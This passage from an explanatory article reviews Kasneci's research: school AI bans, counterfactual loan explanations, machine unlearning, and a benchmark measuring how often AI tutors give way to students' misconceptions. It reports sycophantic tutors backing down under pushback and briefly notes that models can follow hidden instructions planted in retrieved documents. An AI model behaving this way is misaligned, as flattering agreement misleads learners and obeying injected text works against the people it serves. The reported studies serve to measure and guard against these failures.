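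The timing of the measurement matters just as much. Liu's participants did better than the control group while they had GPT-5 and worse once it was gone, so a study that stopped at the practice stage would have found only a benefit. The same is true of Bastani's plain chatbot. Lower mental effort can also look like a benefit in a list of average effects, but in Stadler's experiment it went along with poorer reasoning. The average gains may well be real gains in what students can produce with help, which has some value but is different from learning.

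A Stanford review, which Education Week reported in November 2026, applied a stricter standard of evidence. Only 52 of its 1,686 papers, about 3%, could test cause and effect. In those, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The review is the best overall guide so far, and it supports the 2023 paper's warning about over-reliance more firmly than its hopes for personalised learning. It does not rule out the results of trials like Vanzo's.

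### From one New York ban to another

Kasneci and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their preprint that language models were "here to stay", despite "critical views and even bans". New York City soon seemed to prove them right when its schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban on ChatGPT in May 2023. The ban had been based on fears of misuse and doubts about the program's educational value. Banks wrote in Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the initial fear had overlooked how the technology could help students and teachers, and that students would go on to work in a world where they needed to understand it. Kasneci had said something similar in an interview with TUM in February.

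In September 2026, New York banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. These are the two largest school districts in the United States, Education Week noted in its report on the decisions.

The new bans don't contradict the prediction that language models would last. More than three years later, the models are far better and far more widely used, and school boards can't change that. But "here to stay" was also an argument against banning them, and that argument is weaker. A technology can last without being good for a nine-year-old's reading, and schools already keep many permanent things out of the classroom.

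It is harder to say whether the districts are right. A blanket ban also excludes tutors that give hints but withhold answers, the design that did least harm in Bastani's trial, and it can't stop pupils from asking a chatbot for answers at home. On the other hand, Kasneci and colleagues proposed language models for elementary school children without citing a trial in which such children learned more with them. The experiments by Stadler, Bastani, Vanzo and Liu tested teenagers and adults, so they offer little guidance on the younger children covered by New York's ban.

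## What is Gjergji Kasneci's work on responsible data science, and how has it taken up the paper's concerns?

Gjergji Kasneci had worked mostly on data and automated decisions rather than education before he and Enkelejda Kasneci drafted "ChatGPT for good?". As a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, he helped build YAGO (2007), a knowledge base that lets computers search and combine facts from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. After his doctorate in 2009, he went to Microsoft Research in Cambridge and then to the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. In 2014 he joined SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, where he was chief technology officer from 2017 to 2022. According to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*, he also led a research group at Tübingen from 2018 until 2023, when he took up his present chair.

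For about four years, Kasneci ran the technology of a company whose scores help decide who gets a loan, while his research group studied how to explain such decisions. He knew the practical problem unusually well, but he also had a stake in how people judged it.

TUM's *Our Research Focus in Responsible Data Science* describes AI safety as the chair's "primary mission", though the chair's topics range from fraud detection to healthcare. The work closest to the 2023 paper's concerns covers explanation, privacy, AI tutors that agree too easily, and whether human oversight works.

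### Advice for a rejected applicant

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed a model's decision. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if

2 × income − 3 × debt ≥ 40

with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores only 30, so the bank turns her down. She would have passed with an income of 35, or with a debt of about 6.7. Either fact is more useful to her than the formula, because it gives her something to aim for.

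Researchers usually find such advice by minimising

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ the changed version, f the model's score and s the score she needs. The distance d measures how much she has to change, and λ sets how much weight that distance gets. Which change counts as smallest depends heavily on the choice of distance. In euros, paying off about 3,300 of debt is a smaller change than earning 5,000 more. On a graph of income against debt, the nearest passing point combines about 1,500 more income with 2,300 less debt. A change of occupation has no obvious distance.

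The nearest point may also describe a person who doesn't exist. In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) give the example of a 22-year-old without a college degree who wants a loan. One method's advice is to cut her credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raise her savings from $200 to $600. Another's is to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000. Both would get her the loan, but hardly anyone in her position could follow the second.

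Their solution uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each applicant's data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. The program makes small changes to the compressed version, reconstructs an applicant from each while keeping characteristics such as age fixed, and runs the result through the bank's model. It tries larger changes until the model's decision flips. Because the network has learned the patterns in real applicants' data, the reconstructions tend to resemble real people.

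On two sets of credit data, this method's suggestions resembled real, successful applicants more closely than those of three other methods. They were also harder to follow, because they generally required people to move further up or down the ranking of applicants on measures such as income and debt. A bank therefore has to choose between advice that is realistic and advice that requires little change. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the methods on records, and no applicant tried to follow the advice. Broelemann worked at SCHUFA at the time, so two of the three authors had ties to a credit bureau.

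### When other people delete their data

Even realistic advice can stop working if the model changes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to delete their data, and the company may then have to retrain its model. If retraining changes the weight on debt in the example from 3 to 3.1, the applicant who raised her income to 35 now scores 70 − 31 = 39, and the bank turns her down again. Counterfactual advice is especially vulnerable to such changes because it recommends the smallest sufficient change, which leaves people right at the threshold.

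Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, worked out whose deletion matters most. In a linear model like the bank's, deleting person i shifts the weights by

(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

X is the table of everyone's data and xᵢ is that person's row. The residual rᵢ measures how badly the model fits them, and the leverage hᵢᵢ measures how unusual they are. An unusual person whom the model fits badly therefore has the most influence.

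The researchers then searched for the most damaging deletions in data on law students and home loans. With linear models, deleting five people's data could invalidate up to 95% of the advice. With a model that approximates a very wide neural network, it took about nine. The abstract gives a lower number, two. These are worst cases, and random deletions did far less damage. A bank that gets a handful of ordinary deletion requests has little reason to expect anything close to 95%, but it can't rule out that one comes from someone whose data strongly affects the model. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation*, responded with a method for finding advice that stays valid after such deletions, with guarantees for linear models and some others.

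### Making a language model forget

Both Tübingen papers predate ChatGPT and deal with models that score rows in a table. A language model has no row to delete, and retraining it for every request would cost far too much. The privacy remedies in "ChatGPT for good?" mostly concern how schools and companies collect and store data, so they don't help once the data is in the model.

Kasneci's group now works on machine unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) present a method called PURGE in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. To make a model forget the novelist Stephen King, for example, they use GPT-4 to go through the model's own answers about him and list related names and ideas. They then check the list and keep the 50 most descriptive items.

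The model then answers each question several times. An answer earns 1 if it contains none of the 50 items and 0 if it contains any. Training favours answers that beat the average of their group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four avoids every forbidden item, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version, so it doesn't lose unrelated abilities.

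The results are modest. In a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, the average overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.52 to 0.42 on questions about the famous people it was supposed to forget. Most other abilities changed little. A rival method lowered the overlap to 0.26 but needed about 22 times as much text per person. A score of 0.42 would hardly satisfy someone who had asked for deletion. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge may still be in the model and only be harder to extract.

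Another weakness of PURGE is that the model learns nothing when every answer in a group mentions something forbidden, because no answer beats the average. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) therefore gave answers partial credit in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their best version penalises an item more heavily the closer its connection to the person. After 500 training steps, a model trained this way had forgotten roughly as much as one trained with the original method had after 1,500. A simpler version, which only counts forbidden items, ended slightly worse than the original on all three forgetting tests, although the abstract reports consistently better results for both new versions.

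### Tutors that give in

"ChatGPT for good?" raises the concern that models state falsehoods confidently. The two Kasnecis have since studied AI tutors that back down when a student objects, even when they have good reason to correct the student. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train models partly on what people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that students need "corrective friction", meaning that somebody points out their misconceptions and helps to repair them. A tutor designed to give hints instead of answers, like the one in Bastani's trial, could still back down when a student objects.

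Their position paper, for the machine learning conference ICML, includes a benchmark called EduFrameTrap. It contains 360 misconceptions, 60 in each of six subjects: mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. One language model wrote the misconceptions and another checked them. In each dialogue, a simulated student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one that counts in the evaluation.

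The student pushes back in one of three ways. One is to bring up an advanced context in which the mistake sounds right. For example, a student who insists that 0.999… is less than 1 might mention number systems with infinitely small quantities. The others are appeals to authority ("My notes say...") and to the tutor's sympathy ("Please don't tell me I'm wrong again"). The student also expresses one of three levels of confidence, from "Maybe I'm wrong, but I think" to "I'm pretty sure". Combining these gives nine dialogues per misconception and 3,240 in all, of which 2,268 form the test set.

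The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 14.1% of the 4,529 usable replies gave way. The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses:

| How the student pushes back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeal to sympathy | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All dialogues | 14.2% | 14.0% |

A school that saw only the bottom row would think the two tutors were interchangeable. The student's confidence mattered less than one might expect. The main exception was with advanced contexts, where Claude gave way to 27% of the most tentative students but only 12% and 14% of the two more confident groups.

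### How reliable is the 14%?

It is hard to judge whether a tutor has given in, because correcting a student kindly can look much like giving in kindly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged all the replies, including their own. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies and 5.3% of Claude's, while Claude flagged about 14% of each model's. GPT-5.2 was therefore more lenient towards both sets of replies, and bias towards its own can explain only part of the difference between the judges.

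The two judges disagreed on 530 replies. The Kasnecis settled these themselves and counted 520 of them as failures, about four fifths of all the failures in the results. The headline figure so depends heavily on what two people who have published a position on the subject counted as a failure. They have released the data and the logs, so others can apply a different standard.

The two judges may also have missed many failures. People checked 98 usable replies that both judges had passed and overturned 10 of those verdicts. If the same share of all passed replies were failures, that would add 8.8% of the total (10.2% of the remaining 85.9%) and bring the true failure rate to about 23%. This estimate comes from a small sample, and the usual margin of error gives a range of about 19% to 29%.

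No real students took part. The dialogues come from templates, and both models now have successors. Kasneci and Kasneci say they haven't shown that students form lasting misconceptions when a tutor gives in. They present the result as a warning before a tutor is used, not as an estimate of how often tutors in general give in.

### Is it a safety problem?

One of the three objections the paper discusses is that a tutor that agrees too readily is a poor product but not a danger, and that calling it a safety problem makes the word "safety" less meaningful. The Kasnecis reply that students trust a tutor and rarely check what it tells them, so a tutor that systematically avoids correcting them does harm where correction is most needed. This is plausible, but it depends on a lasting effect that they haven't yet measured.

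Another objection is that a tutor should often defer to the teacher, for example on notation. They agree, and count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or blurs a misconception. But the student's notes in EduFrameTrap are always wrong, whereas in a real classroom they are usually right. A tutor that contradicted every student would therefore score very well despite being terrible to learn from. Adding dialogues in which the student is right would fix this.

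The last objection is that blunt correction can discourage students and even worsen their performance. The answer to this is convincing, because the scoring allows any amount of warmth and tact as long as the correction is still there, and most of the replies met that standard.

The recommendations are also more specific about who should act than most of the 2023 paper's remedies. Developers should train models to resist such pressure, and whoever introduces an AI tutor into classrooms should first ask how often it fails under each type of pressure.

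### Five layers of safety

A tutor's replies are only part of what can go wrong in a school. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety depends on the whole arrangement of models, people and institutions. They divide it into five layers, each of which they call a form of "integrity":

- **Epistemic:** whether the system presents evidence and uncertainty honestly enough for people to know how far to rely on it
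- **Control:** whether it follows only legitimate instructions and stays within its permissions
- **Temporal:** whether it remains safe over long conversations, stored memories and updates
- **Organisational:** whether the institution can still check it, overrule it and say who is responsible
- **Ecosystem:** whether AI-generated material spoils the information that people and later models depend on

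Improving one layer can weaken another. For example, letting a model look up documents may make its answers more accurate, but a document can contain hidden instructions that the model then follows.

The first layer concerns what the authors call calibration debt, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its reliability justifies. Suppose an AI drafts grades for 100 essays a week and gets two wrong. A teacher who checks every draft will find both. After a good month, she checks only ten a week and finds a mistake about once every five weeks. The system seems to have improved, but she now misses nine out of ten mistakes.

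This makes over-reliance harder to correct than it looked in 2023, because experience with the system can make it worse. The paper cites studies in which explanations didn't reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice. That result is awkward for research on explainable AI, to which Gjergji Kasneci has contributed a great deal. The paper recommends links to sources, accurate displays of uncertainty, and steps that make people think before they accept an important recommendation. It also suggests occasional blind tests using cases with known answers.

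### From human oversight to testing the overseer

"ChatGPT for good?" recommends human oversight as a remedy, while the 2026 paper treats it as something that can itself fail. The 2026 paper uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person officially reviews the output but can't exercise independent judgement, because they lack the time, expertise, evidence or authority. A teacher with half an hour to approve 120 machine-drafted grades has 15 seconds for each, so her approval is weak evidence that the grades are right.

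A high approval rate could mean that the model is good or that nobody is really checking, so the authors want institutions to measure whether reviewers are able to check and overrule the system. A school could plant ten wrong grades among the drafts and count how many the teacher corrects. It could also set a minimum time per case, record how often reviewers overrule the system, name one person responsible for it, and decide beforehand what would make the school stop using it.

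The later paper doesn't cite "ChatGPT for good?" or acknowledge a change of mind. The change is one of emphasis more than a reversal, because the 2023 paper already recommended training for teachers. But the Kasnecis now ask for evidence that a reviewer can catch mistakes, which is clearly better than mostly just recommending review, as they did in 2023.

The five-layer framework synthesizes other people's research and contains no measurements of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci say that it doesn't establish how common any of these failures are, and that nobody has validated their proposed indicators across different settings. They also concede that closer monitoring can mean more work for reviewers. The drawings of calibration debt and of risk building up over time contain no data. The sycophancy paper cites the framework when it describes sycophancy in tutoring as relevant to safety, but the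 citation adds only an argument, without independent evidence.
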